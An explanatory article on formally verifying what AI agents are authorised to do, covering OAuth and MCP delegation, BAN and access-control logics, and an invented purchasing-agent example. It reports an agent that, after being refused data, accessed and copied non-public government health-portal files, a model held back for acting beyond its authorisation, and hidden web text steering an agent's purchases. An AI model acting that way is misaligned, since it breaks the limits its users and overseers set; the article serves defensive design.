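# Formal assurance of what an AI agent is authorised to do

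## What it means for an AI agent to be authorised

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions in other systems, such as buying goods, booking travel or changing records. It acts on permission from a person or an organisation, usually given as a token, which is a digitally signed record that the agent presents with its request. Formal assurance is the attempt to establish, through logic and documented evidence, which actions the permission covers and whether the running system limits the agent to them. Computer scientists developed much of the logic before AI agents existed, for people, servers and cryptographic keys, and the question now is how well it applies to software that chooses its own next step.

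### Identity, permission and ability

Security engineers use the word principal for any party that can make statements or send requests, including people, servers, keys and agents. Authentication establishes which principal a message comes from, and authorisation determines whether that principal may perform a given action. A shop may know for certain that a request came from a customer's agent without knowing whether the customer lets that agent spend money. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and adds auditability, meaning that all parties can check that nobody has altered the claims and credentials.

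A principal's authority is the set of actions it may perform, with their limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent mechanisms, distinguishes permissions, grants and approvals. A permission covers one specific operation. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or widens the grant.

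An agent's authority to act is separate from its technical ability to do so. An agent may have a payment tool but no authority to pay anyone, or it may hold a valid token for a service that is down. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and sends it to a named recipient. The assistant needs separate authority to read the records, pass them to an outside processing service, share the draft with a reviewing agent and send the final text, because permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to transmit it. Delivery of the finished report to the right recipient is therefore poor evidence that the assistant stayed within its authority at each step.

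Two events of 2026 show why the distinction matters. In June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the agent had already been refused certain data, and that it copied non-public statistics and internal files; OpenAI noticed on 11 August and told the government on 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems,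 as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that in some tests the model carried on without asking the user for permission. These press accounts give no failure rates, so they support only the modest conclusion that a leading developer did not trust its newest model to stay within its permissions, which is why a service that receives an agent's requests needs its own check.

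### Messages, keys and freshness

Protocol designers write `A → B: X` for "A sends the message X to B". The arrow shows little more than what is intended. On an open network, somebody may read X, change it, or send it again later, and B can observe only that a message has arrived.

Cryptography limits who could have sent a message. Suppose A and B share a secret key K, and A sends `{X}K`, which is X encrypted under K in a way that exposes tampering. B can conclude that the message came from someone who holds K. But B also holds K, so B cannot prove to an outsider that A wrote it. Public-key cryptography solves this problem. A keeps a private key, `K_A⁻¹`, and publishes the matching public key, `K_A`. A signed message, `{X}K_A⁻¹`, is X together with a signature that only the holder of the private key can produce and that anyone can check with the public key.

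A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed X, but not when. Someone who records a signed order on Monday can send the identical order on Tuesday, and the signature will still be valid. One remedy is a nonce, a value used only once. B sends A a fresh random number `N_B`, A signs it along with the message, and B knows that A signed after B chose the number. The other remedy is a timestamp, which doesn't require B to send anything first but does require both sides' clocks to agree.

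### How agents receive permission now

Most agents that hold permissions of their own get them through OAuth, a family of standards by which one online service obtains access to a person's resources at another. South and colleagues use the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. OAuth calls the calendar service the client and the airline's system the resource server. The client sends the traveller's browser to a third component, the authorisation server, with a list of scopes, which are short labels such as `files:read` that name kinds of access. After the traveller logs in and approves the list, the authorisation server issues an access token, which the client attaches to each request. The traveller has to be present to consent but can be offline afterwards, because OAuth's designers wanted access to continue in the traveller's absence.

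An agent that holds a token sometimes needs a second, narrower one for a sub-agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes how the agent can request one from the authorisation server using OAuth Token Exchange. The server keeps control of policy and can withdraw tokens fairly easily, but the exchange adds a round trip. Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer, which is faster but makes withdrawal much harder. The white paper also recommends that tokens identify both the user who delegated and the agent that acts. At present, many agents act under their users' identities, so the service's logs don't show whether the user or the agent acted.

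The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced to connect language models to tools and data, had no authentication in its first design. Its current authorisation rules, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July 2026 and build on a draft of OAuth 2.1. They are optional, so an implementation may have no authorisation at all, and programs that communicate locally over standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead. Where the rules apply, the client first sends a request without a token. The MCP server rejects it and returns the address of a document that identifies its authorisation server, usually along with the scopes that the request needs. The client then opens a browser, the user authorises access, and the client obtains a token and tries again.

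Two of the requirements bear directly on authority. First, the client must name the server for which it wants the token, and a server must reject any token that the issuer did not intend for it, so that a token for a photo archive does not give access to a bank account. Second, when a token lacks the scopes for the next operation, the server responds with the missing scopes, and the client requests a new token that covers those and everything it requested before. This "step-up" keeps a task from losing permissions halfway through, but it also widens the tokens as the work goes on, which is in tension with the same document's advice to request only what is necessary.

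Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorisation in the July revision and notes that none of them is a new idea. They tighten the links between parties. For instance, a client must check which authorisation server a response came from, and may not use credentials issued by one authorisation server with another. The rules don't cover how the MCP server itself gets access to a sales database or a payment service. When South surveyed the field in 2025, developers often used custom code for this.

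South and colleagues propose extending OAuth and its companion for logins, OpenID Connect, so that a service can verify whom an agent acts for. The user logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there. The scheme uses three tokens, the first of which is the user's ordinary ID token. The Agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and specifies the scope of the delegation, an expiry time or an address for checking revocation, and possibly an address for audit logs. For a flight purchase, they recommend keeping the credit card number out of the agent's instructions and letting the agent buy from a booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit.

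They insist that a limit of this kind belongs in a machine-readable policy. Plain-language instructions are easy to write, but "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts, and an attacker who can slip text into the model's input may get it to ignore them. As a compromise, they propose that a language model translate the user's sentence into formal rules, which the user reads and confirms. They leave the reliability of that translation to future work, but it matters a good deal, since a user who could spot every mistake in the formal rules could probably have written them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses the same problem for purchases. According to South, the user signs an "intent mandate" recording the instruction and later a "cart mandate" for the specific purchase. For pre-authorised tasks, the agent may produce the cart mandate itself, provided that the conditions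 of the intent mandate are met exactly.

### Which assumptions agents break

OAuth consent assumes that a person at a browser can see what access the client is about to get. An agent often does not know in advance which resources it will need. It finds out by working on the task, perhaps hours after its user has left, and two routes to the same goal may require quite different permissions. South describes an agent told to shift an advertising budget towards the adverts that attract most clicks, which could mean hundreds of separate operations in a few seconds. A user asked to approve each one would stop reading the prompts and start approving them by reflex. The CIBA standard lets an agent request approval on the user's phone and carry on with other work meanwhile, which helps when the user is absent but does not reduce the number of requests. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*,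 judge that CIBA cannot keep up with autonomous agents.

Approvals can also become outdated before the agent acts on them. Zhou and Zhang point out that a queued message may go out after the user has withdrawn consent or the recipient has changed, and a check made when the agent prepared the message would not catch this.

The other assumption is that delegation has one step, from a user to a client. Agents, however, hand parts of their work to other agents, sometimes in other organisations. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0 handles a single step well but has no adequate way to link several. Permissions should narrow at every step and never widen (attenuation), and the service that receives the final request should be able to verify the whole path back to the user. In practice, many organisations do not yet handle even the single step properly. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing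 that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. When ten agents share a key, authentication can show that one of them sent a request, but not which one.

Tabata expects established OAuth practice to remain highly applicable, whereas Otsuka and colleagues hold that engineering effort alone will not close the gaps. Much of this disagreement comes from the different cases they consider. Tabata writes about the link between a client and a server, where the July rules are precise and checkable. Otsuka and colleagues are mostly concerned with chains of agents across organisations and with whether an agent's behaviour will match its credentials, which the MCP rules do little to address.

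### A constructed example

The following case is invented, and simpler than a real shop would be. Alice wants a purchasing agent, G, to order supplies from a merchant, M. She tells an authorisation server, S, what G may do, and S signs a token containing this statement, T:

> G may order from M for Alice, up to $2,000 an order and $5,000 a week, and may pass part of this authority on to sub-agents.

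T also contains G's public key and an expiry date. In the design of South and colleagues Alice would sign the delegation herself; here S signs, as in ordinary OAuth, and M has to rely on S's word about what Alice permits. An order then takes three messages:

```
(1)  S → G:  {T}K_S⁻¹
(2)  M → G:  N_M
(3)  G → M:  {T}K_S⁻¹, {order, N_M}K_G⁻¹
```

M must now decide whether to accept the order. It checks S's signature on T, confirms that T names M and has not expired, and uses the key in T to check G's signature on the order. The nonce `N_M` rules out an old order that somebody has recorded and sent again. M must also check the amounts. Suppose G has ordered goods for $1,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. A third order, for $1,500, is under the limit for a single order, but M should refuse it because it would bring the week's total to $5,300, which is over the weekly limit. Signatures can't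 show this, so M has to keep a running total. The protocol that carries the order may not help with this. The July revision of MCP removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls has to use explicit handles (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

Sub-agents make a spending limit harder to enforce. If G gives a sub-agent H a token for $3,000 a week and keeps its own for $5,000, neither token exceeds what Alice granted, but together they allow $8,000 a week. M can enforce the limit only if it counts spending under both tokens against the same total. Some bad orders are also within the rules. If Alice wanted printer paper and G buys $1,950 worth of office chairs, G has misunderstood her but has not exceeded its authority.

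The three lines above, with their explanation in English, are an informal protocol. To reason about it strictly, someone has to translate it into formulas, which make up a formal model. From the model and a list of assumptions (that S's private key is secret, that S is to be believed about Alice's permissions), a logic may yield a proof that M is entitled to treat the order as recent, as G's own, and as covered by T. The proof covers only the formulas, so the claim that M's actual server never accepts an order beyond Alice's limits needs a further argument, called an assurance case, which ties the proof to the code, keys and counters in use. If an auditor later finds a week in M's records that comes to $5,300, or S discovers that its private key has leaked, somebody has to work out which part of the argument has failed and whether G should go on ordering in the meantime.

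## How authentication logic derives belief from messages

M receives two signed pieces of data, a token from S and an order from G, and has to decide what they entitle it to believe. An authentication logic is a set of formal rules for deriving such beliefs, one step at a time, from the messages a principal receives and the assumptions it already holds. The first, BAN logic, is named after Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham. They presented it in a 1989 report, *A Logic of Authentication*, because published protocols, although only a few messages long, often contained mistakes that their designers had missed. A year later, their shorter journal article with the same title replaced the report's special symbols with English words, which the formulas below also use.

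### Constructs and rules

P and Q stand for principals, X for a statement and K for a key.

- `P believes X`: P may act as though X is true. X may still be false.
- `P sees X`: somebody has sent P a message containing X, and P can read it, if necessary after decrypting it.
- `P said X`: P at some time sent a message containing X, and believed X when it did so. The message may be old.
- `P controls X`: P has jurisdiction over X, so others should trust P on whether X is true.
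- `fresh(X)`: nobody sent X in any message before the current run of the protocol.
- `K is a good key for P and Q`: nobody will ever discover the shared key K except P, Q and principals that one of them trusts. For public keys the corresponding formula is `K is P's public key`, which means that nobody except P and those P trusts will discover the private key `K⁻¹`.

BAN logic combines statements only with "and", written as a comma. It has no "not", "or" or "if". It divides time into only two periods, the past before the current run began and the present since then.

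Three rules do most of the work. In each, the formulas above the line are what P must already have, and the formula below is what P may conclude. The message-meaning rule identifies the sender:

```
P believes (K is Q's public key),   P sees {X}K⁻¹
-------------------------------------------------
              P believes (Q said X)
```

If P believes that K is Q's public key and sees X signed with the matching private key, P may believe that Q once said X. The rule for shared keys also requires P to be sure that it did not send the message itself, since P holds the same key.

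The nonce-verification rule moves from the past to the present:

```
P believes fresh(X),   P believes (Q said X)
--------------------------------------------
          P believes (Q believes X)
```

If X is too new to come from an earlier run, Q must have said it during the current run, and so still believes it. X must not contain any encrypted part, because Q could have passed that part on without being able to read it.

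The jurisdiction rule moves from Q's belief to P's:

```
P believes (Q controls X),   P believes (Q believes X)
------------------------------------------------------
                   P believes X
```

Some smaller rules deal with lists. A principal that believes a list of statements believes each of them, and a message with one fresh part is fresh as a whole. However, if Q said X and Q said Y, it does not follow that Q said them together. Otherwise, an attacker could combine a fresh nonce from one message with an old order from another to make the order look recent.

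### The four stages of an analysis

The analyst first idealises the protocol by replacing each message with a formula that states its content. A message may become the formula X if anyone who receives it can infer that the sender believed X when sending it. Burrows and colleagues leave out everything sent unencrypted and unsigned, since anyone could have forged it. They idealise protocols by hand, and a later section covers the errors this step introduces.

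Next the analyst writes down the assumptions: who holds which keys, which nonces and timestamps are fresh, and whom each principal trusts on what. Third, the analyst states the goals. For a protocol that gives A and B a shared key, the goal might be that both believe the key is good. A stronger goal is that each also believes that the other believes it. Burrows and colleagues acknowledge room for debate about which goals are right. In the final stage, the proof, the analyst adds after each message that the recipient sees it, then applies the rules until they have derived the goals or nothing more follows.

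Failed proofs were often the most useful. In a protocol that Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978, a server S sends A a new key for talking to B, along with an encrypted copy for A to pass on. B's copy contains nothing that B knows to be fresh, so B can conclude only that S once said the key was good. To get further, the analyst has to assume that the key is new. According to Burrows and colleagues, the designers had not realised they were assuming this. Because B cannot check the key's age, an intruder who has worked out an old key can replay the old message and get B to use that key again. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco had pointed out the danger in 1981, but the logic shows exactly which line of the proof depends on the assumption.

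A draft of the X.509 standard had a similar fault, because it did not require the recipient in one version of the protocol to check the first message's timestamp. Without that check, the derivation stops at "A said X". Burrows and colleagues used this gap to build an attack in which an intruder replays A's old message to B, then tricks A into signing the nonce that B sends back. They found security problems in four of the eight protocols in their report and unnecessary material in six.

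### The Alice token, line by line

Let X stand for the part of Alice's token that matters here, "G may order for Alice up to $2,000". The weekly limit stays with M's running total. The token also contains G's public key, and S now adds a timestamp, `t_S`, showing when it signed. With `key(G)` short for "`K_G` is G's public key", the last message of the protocol becomes:

```
G → M:  {X, key(G), t_S}K_S⁻¹,  {order, N_M}K_G⁻¹
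```

M's own message, which carries the nonce `N_M` in clear, drops out. For the token alone, M needs three assumptions:

```
A1   M believes (K_S is S's public key)
A2   M believes fresh(t_S)
A3   M believes (S controls X)
```

The goal is "M believes X".

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M sees {X, key(G), t_S}K_S⁻¹ | M has received the token |
| 2 | M believes (S said (X, key(G), t_S)) | Message meaning, from line 1 and A1 |
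| 3 | M believes fresh(X, key(G), t_S) | One part is fresh, by A2 |
| 4 | M believes (S believes (X, key(G), t_S)) | Nonce verification, from lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | M believes (S believes X) | Splitting the list in line 4 |
| 6 | M believes X | Jurisdiction, from line 5 and A3 |

Without A1 the derivation cannot start. Without A2 it stops at line 2, where M can conclude that S once said X, but not that S said it recently. Without A3 it stops at line 5, where M has established that S currently holds that G may order for Alice, but has no reason to act on it. M could reach line 5 in the same way for the views of any other server with a known key. Only A3 makes S's statement count as permission, and no message in the protocol supports A3. It comes from M's owners, who decided to trust S on this subject before the first message arrived.

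A3 must also be general, because M does not know in advance which agents will turn up or with what limits. The full assumption is that, for every agent g and every amount n, S controls "g may order for Alice up to n". The proof then substitutes G for g and $2,000 for n. When one grant of jurisdiction sits inside another, the position of "for every" changes the meaning. If M believes that, for every n, S controls "Alice controls the limit n", then S can confirm Alice's authority over $2,000 without confirming it over $20,000. If M believes that S controls "for every n, Alice controls the limit n", then S has authority only over the statement that Alice controls every limit.

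M could instead treat Alice as the authority and S as her messenger. Burrows's "wide-mouthed frog" protocol, in the 1989 report, has this structure, with a server that passes on what one party believes to another. S would sign "Alice believes X", and M would replace A3 with two assumptions, that S controls "Alice believes X" and that Alice controls X. M would then apply the jurisdiction rule twice and reach the same conclusion, but an auditor could ask separately whether S reports Alice's beliefs accurately and whether Alice is entitled to give the permission.

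A2 is a problem when G reuses a token. In BAN logic, a statement is fresh if nobody sent it before the current run. If G uses Monday's token again on Wednesday, `t_S` is no longer fresh, even though the token has not expired. Burrows and colleagues face the same problem in Kerberos, a login system developed at MIT. They simplify by combining a ticket's lifetime with its timestamp and treating the result as a nonce. M could likewise count every unexpired token as fresh, but nonce verification would then let M conclude on Wednesday that S still believes X. M knows only that S believed X on Monday and set a later expiry date, so line 4 is false if Alice changed her mind on Tuesday.

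### Whether the request comes from G

Line 6 concerns what G may do, and leaves open who is asking. Anyone who copies the token from the network can present it to M with an order of their own, and M will correctly derive that G may order for Alice. So M needs a second derivation, about the order itself, with two more assumptions:

```
A4   M believes (S controls key(G))
A5   M believes fresh(N_M)
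```

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | M believes key(G) | Splitting line 4, then jurisdiction with A4 |
| 8 | M sees {order, N_M}K_G⁻¹ | M has received the order |
| 9 | M believes (G said (order, N_M)) | Message meaning, from lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | M believes fresh(order, N_M) | One part is fresh, by A5 |
| 11 | M believes (G believes (order, N_M)) | Nonce verification, from lines 9 and 10 |
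| 12 | M believes (G believes order) | Splitting the list in line 11 |

A5 is easier to justify than A2 because M has just chosen `N_M` itself. The intruder with the copied token fails at line 8 because it has no signature over the new nonce made with `K_G⁻¹`.

M has now concluded that G may order up to $2,000 and that G has just asked for something. BAN logic cannot combine these conclusions, because it has no "if" for expressing the policy "if G may order up to $2,000 and asks for less, accept", and no arithmetic for comparing the two sums. An ordinary program could make the comparison, but that step would be outside the proof. The access-control logics in the next section, which are built on "says" and "speaks for", are designed for that step.

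### Delegating to a workstation by smart card

Burrows and Abadi soon applied their logic to delegation, working with Charles Kaufman and Butler Lampson on *Authentication and Delegation with Smart-cards*. They considered a user who wants a workstation, perhaps a public terminal in a hotel, to fetch her files from a remote server. If she types in her password, the workstation gets all her authority and can keep the password for later. Their solution is a smart card that signs a limited permission for the workstation. The most capable version has its own keyboard, display and clock. With this card, the protocol works as follows.

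1. The workstation W creates a new pair of keys for the session and sends the public one, `K_d`, to the card, signed and timestamped.
2. The card reads two certificates from a certification authority. One gives W's public key, and the other states that the user may let W choose a key for her. The card then displays W's name.
3. The user approves by typing her PIN on the card's keyboard, where W cannot see it.
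4. The card signs a delegation certificate stating that `K_d` is a public key of the user, with a timestamp.
5. W sends this certificate to the file server F, along with one in which the certification authority vouches for the card's key and for the card's right to set a key for the user.

F applies the same rules as M. It identifies the card as the signer, checks the timestamp, and uses the card's jurisdiction over the user's keys to conclude that `K_d` is one of them. From then on, F treats anything W signs with the new private key as coming from the user. The protocol also convinces the user that the display in front of her belongs to W, and convinces W that she is at its keyboard.

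Writing out the assumptions showed how much trust the scheme needs. The user must trust W to choose a key. In this analysis, everyone must trust the certification authority completely. W must trust the user's claim to be at the keyboard. Abadi and colleagues call this a simplification, because W actually trusts whoever makes that claim to identify themselves properly through the card, which their logic could not express in a single formula. F receives no information about W. Only the user and her card check whether the workstation is suitable, and F cannot distinguish her requests from the workstation's. Services today have the same problem when an agent acts under its user's identity.

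The second protocol uses a cheaper card that has a display but no clock or keyboard and cannot decrypt. Without a clock, the card could sign a certificate dated far in the future, which a dishonest workstation could then use after the card was removed. It might also accept a workstation whose own certificate had expired. The protocol therefore relies on a trusted time service. Its certificate names W explicitly and expresses the user's belief that W controls the choice of her key. F can now check W for itself and grant some of W's requests while refusing others. The user has less assurance, since she relies on W's own claim to be the machine named on the display, but her authority can go only to the machine named there.

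In a third design, an online "trusted agent" checks the workstation. The card will sign anything the workstation gives it, so nobody believes the card's signature unless a certificate from the trusted agent comes with it. An attacker who takes over the trusted agent still cannot impersonate the user, because the agent does not have her card's key.

Compared with Alice's token, these certificates contain little about the extent of the authority. The certificate "`K_d` is the user's public key" has an expiry time but no spending limit or list of permitted files. The paper mentions a certificate that would let a workstation handle the user's remote files for an hour. Its discussion of the most capable card also considers separate roles for a user who is both a researcher and a manager. The proofs leave both out, so the analysis supports the claim that F may treat W's requests as the user's but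 hardly addresses which requests F should grant.

### Honest principals and permanent beliefs

BAN logic allows for hostile outsiders who copy and replay messages, but it assumes that the protocol's principals are honest, meaning that they believe whatever they say. Burrows and colleagues say explicitly that they do not deal with untrustworthy principals, weak encryption, leaked secrets or implementation mistakes.

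Honesty is a plausible assumption about S, whose job is to report permissions correctly, but it is much harder to defend for G. Suppose a web page contains hidden text that leads G to order a games console. G signs the order and M's fresh nonce with its own key. All the signatures are genuine, so M derives line 12 exactly as it would for an order that Alice wanted. The limit in X protects Alice here by capping the damage at $2,000 an order.

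The other restriction is that a belief a principal holds at any point in a run lasts until the run ends. In the semantics of the 1989 report, each principal's set of beliefs can grow from one state to the next but never shrink. If Alice cancels G's permission after M has reached line 6 and before M ships the goods, no rule removes X from M's beliefs. S could send M a second signed statement, "G may no longer order for Alice", and M would believe that as well. Since the logic has no "not", the two statements would not count as contradictory. Beliefs do not carry over automatically into the next run, so M can start again from different assumptions, but the logic does not specify how to choose them. A later section covers how to withdraw beliefs.

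### The search for a semantics

A proof in BAN logic shows that one formula follows from others by the rules. Judging the rules requires a semantics, an independent account of when each formula is true. A logic is sound if its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and complete if its rules can derive everything that is valid under the semantics.

The 1989 report had a limited semantics, in which each principal has a set of messages and a set of beliefs, and the rules apply to both. "P believes X" is true whenever X is in P's set of beliefs. Soundness and completeness follow trivially, as Burrows and colleagues remark, because the rules were used to fill the sets. They added truth conditions for other constructs, such as `said` and `fresh`, but nothing in the semantics guarantees that a belief is true.

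Abadi and Tuttle (1991), in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, wanted a definition of belief that did not depend on the rules. They adopted a standard idea from philosophical logic, that a principal believes a statement if it is true in every situation the principal considers possible. On its own, this definition would prevent M from ever believing A1, because the runs that look the same to M always include one in which an attacker has guessed `K_S⁻¹` by luck. So they let each principal consider only "good" runs, in which its initial assumptions hold. "M believes X" then means that X is true in every good run that M cannot tell apart from the actual one. If S's private key has leaked, the actual run may not be among the good ones, and M's belief can be false even though every step of the proof is correct.

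They also removed the honesty assumption. One reason was that some perfectly reasonable protocols require a principal to forward messages that it has no reason to believe. They introduced `P says X`, meaning that P has sent X during the present run, and rewrote two of the three main rules:

```
fresh(X)  and  P said X       implies   P says X
P controls X  and  P says X   implies   X
```

In the Alice derivation, line 4 becomes "M believes (S says (X, key(G), t_S))", and line 6 still follows. M ends up believing that G says the order, which is a claim about what G signed. This is a considerable improvement when G is a program built on a language model, because M can check a signature but can hardly check whether G believes anything. A3 now expresses the trust in S, since it means that X is true whenever S says it.

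Abadi and Tuttle proved their version sound but doubted that it was complete. They gave a formula that is always true but that they could not see how to derive. They also added "not" to the language, but proofs about protocols may still use only formulas that stay true once they become true. These proofs therefore still cannot handle a permission that Alice can cancel.

Other researchers had been extending BAN in different directions. In 1994, Syverson and van Oorschot's *On Unifying Some Cryptographic Protocol Logics* combined four logics from the BAN family into one, SVO, with a single semantics. It also reported that one of Abadi and Tuttle's axioms was unsound as printed, so a soundness proof written by hand can evidently contain mistakes too. Abadi and Tuttle already had a correction.

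Two years later Syverson and van Oorschot, in *A Unified Cryptographic Protocol Logic*, separated digital signatures from encryption, which suits a token like Alice's better than BAN's single notation for both. They also replaced idealisation with explicit premises. For each message the analyst states what the recipient received, which parts it can recognise, and how it interprets them. Their example is again the Needham–Schroeder protocol. Under BAN analysis, A believes that B believes in the new key, because B has sent A a nonce encrypted under it. But a nonce is a random number, so A cannot distinguish a decrypted nonce from decrypted rubbish. An attacker can send any random string of the right length, and A will carry on although B is absent. Burrows and colleagues had excluded this by assuming at the beginning that every encrypted message contains enough redundancy for the recipient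 to notice a wrong key. The attack works only where that general assumption is false, so it does not refute their proof.

The possible-situations definition has its own drawback, logical omniscience, which means that a principal believes everything that follows from its beliefs, however hard it would be to work out. Cohen and Dam, in *A Completeness Result for BAN Logic*, give the example of a fresh message M′. If M′ is fresh, so is `{M′}K`, which is M′ encrypted under the key K. On the usual definition, anyone who knows that M′ is fresh also knows that `{M′}K` is fresh, even without the key and without knowing what the encrypted message contains. Their solution is to match each message with its counterparts in other possible situations. For example, an agent might receive a message it cannot decrypt, which could be B's name encrypted under one key or C's name encrypted under another. These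 two messages are counterparts because they play the same part in what the agent has observed. The agent knows something about the message it received only if the corresponding statement is true of the message's counterpart in every possible situation.

With this change, Cohen and Dam obtained a logic that is sound, complete and decidable. Decidable means that a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a formula is valid. The logic is close to BAN, with a finite stock of messages, but it interprets belief as knowledge and drops `controls`. Only true things can be known, so if M knows that S knows X, X must be true and no separate jurisdiction rule is needed. In Alice's case, however, M's conclusion depends on the assumption that S has authority over X. Without it, M would have to justify the claim that S knows X, which is at least as demanding as A3.

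*An Epistemic Foundation for Authentication Logics* (2017), by Joseph Halpern, Ron van der Meyden and Riccardo Pucella, translates BAN's constructs into a general logic of knowledge, time and probability, in which belief is a form of probabilistic knowledge. This logic needs no special treatment for an attacker who guesses a key by luck, because M can believe that the key is safe while allowing a tiny probability that it is not. The paper also distinguishes a string of bits from the message it encodes, so a principal can hold the string without knowing the message.

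### The rule for hash functions

The 1989 report contains a further rule, which has attracted an objection of a more specific kind. Signing a long message is slow, so in practice a signer computes a hash, a short digest of the message, and signs that. The designers of a hash function H try to make it infeasible to find two messages with the same digest. Burrows and colleagues added this rule:

```
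P believes (Q said H(X)),   P sees X
------------------------------------
       P believes (Q said X)
```

*On BAN Logic and Hash Functions* (Wouter Teepe, 2009) objects that the rule is unjustified, because having the hash of a message does not prove that one has the message. Suppose a sub-agent H1 prepares an order for office chairs, sends G only the digest, and asks G to sign it. G signs without seeing the order, and H1 sends the full text to M along with G's signature. M sees that G signed the order's digest and concludes by the rule that G said the order. That conclusion is false, even though H works perfectly and nobody has stolen a key.

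Burrows and colleagues had noticed the problem. They compare signing a digest to a manager signing a subordinate's document without reading it. Recipients will hold the manager to the document's contents, so they argue that signing the digest should count as signing the text, provided that the manager is not careless. This is a reasonable policy for assigning responsibility but an unsafe rule of inference, because the proviso is not among the premises and an analyst who lists every assumption in the proof will therefore omit it.

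Teepe's objection applies to proofs that use the hash rule. The derivation from line 1 to line 12 does not use that rule, because the idealised messages show S and G signing the full text. But M's software will almost certainly verify signatures over digests, so the derivation describes that software correctly only if S and G each compute the digest from a text they hold. This is easy to arrange for S, which writes the token itself. G's developers would have to make sure that G never signs a digest supplied by somebody else.

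## How access-control logic handles delegation and its limits

An access-control logic lets M get from its separate beliefs about G's authority and G's order to a decision to accept or refuse the order, a step missing from BAN logic. Much of the later work builds on two papers from the early 1990s, written by overlapping groups at Digital Equipment Corporation. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes a working system and the theory behind it. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) develops the mathematics.

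### Says, controls and speaks for

In the formulas below, A and B are principals and s is a statement or a request.

- `A says s`: M may proceed as though A had made the statement s.
- `A controls s`: if A says s, then s is true.
- `A speaks for B`: whenever A says something, B says it too.

A request such as "ship the paper" is not obviously true or false, so Lampson and colleagues interpret it as the statement "it would be a good thing to ship the paper". M carries out a request once it has derived that statement. For each request, M keeps an access-control list of the principals that control the request.

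When M verifies a signature on s with the public key `K_G`, it starts from `K_G says s`. People and programs reach M only through keys or other channels, so M needs "speaks for" to connect a key to a person or program it recognises. The logic has "if" and "not", which BAN lacks, but it has no notion of freshness, so M still needs its nonce to rule out old orders.

Lampson and colleagues add a hand-off rule, by which a principal can appoint another to speak for it:

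```
A says (B speaks for A)
-----------------------
    B speaks for A
```

The justification given for hand-off is that B could otherwise ask A to make each statement, with the same result as long as A is available and competent.

### From a sub-agent's key to M's decision

Suppose G has engaged a sub-agent, H, to buy paper. H sends M the request r, "ship $300 worth of paper and charge Alice", signed with its own key. M's policy contains four premises:

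```
P1   K_S speaks for S
P2   S controls (K_G speaks for G)
P3   S controls (G speaks for Alice)
P4   Alice controls r
```

M also receives four signed messages. The first two come from S and together serve as Alice's token, without its limits for now. The third is G's certificate for H's key, and the fourth is the request.

```
C1   K_S says (K_G speaks for G)
C2   K_S says (G speaks for Alice)
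C3   K_G says (K_H speaks for G)
C4   K_H says r
```

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S says (K_G speaks for G) | C1 and P1 |
| 2 | K_G speaks for G | Line 1 and P2 |
| 3 | S says (G speaks for Alice) | C2 and P1 |
| 4 | G speaks for Alice | Line 3 and P3 |
| 5 | G says (K_H speaks for G) | C3 and line 2 |
| 6 | K_H speaks for G | Hand-off, from line 5 |
| 7 | G says r | C4 and line 6 |
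| 8 | Alice says r | Lines 7 and 4 |
| 9 | r | Line 8 and P4 |

Line 8 means only that M may treat the request r as Alice's, even though she has never seen it.

P3 has the same role as A3 in the BAN derivation and, like A3, has to cover any agent, not only G. Trusting S to appoint Alice's agents therefore means trusting it with everything Alice can do at M, because S could create a key of its own, certify that the key speaks for Alice, and use it to issue any order that Alice could.

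Line 6 depends on hand-off. Lampson and colleagues adopt it as a general axiom "for simplicity", but add in a footnote that it would be better to assume only some instances, because the general axiom is too powerful when A is a group. Abadi and colleagues decline to adopt it in general for the same reason. Suppose M keeps a group called Buyers, and every member speaks for the group. If G is a member and signs "`K_X` speaks for Buyers", the group counts as having said so, and by hand-off `K_X` then speaks for Buyers. Any member, including an agent that has just read a malicious web page, could therefore enrol strangers.

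The general axiom also makes it impossible to forbid sub-agents. Alice's token allows G to pass on part of its authority, but M would derive line 6 even if the token prohibited this. To enforce such a prohibition, M must apply hand-off only to agents whose tokens permit delegation. Even then, G could get round it by signing every order that H sent it, though M would at least have G's signature on each order, which would help an auditor.

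### Restricting what a delegate can say

The proof above would be the same if r were a request for $50,000 worth of laptops or a change to Alice's delivery address, provided that Alice controls such requests. H was engaged to buy paper, but "speaks for" covers every statement, so the $2,000 limit no longer applies and M lets H do anything Alice can do there.

Lampson and colleagues suggest a qualified version that holds only for certain statements, such as requests to read, or statements about one file. Writing X for the permitted set, the rule becomes:

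```
B speaks for A on X,   B says s,   s is in X
--------------------------------------------
                  A says s
```

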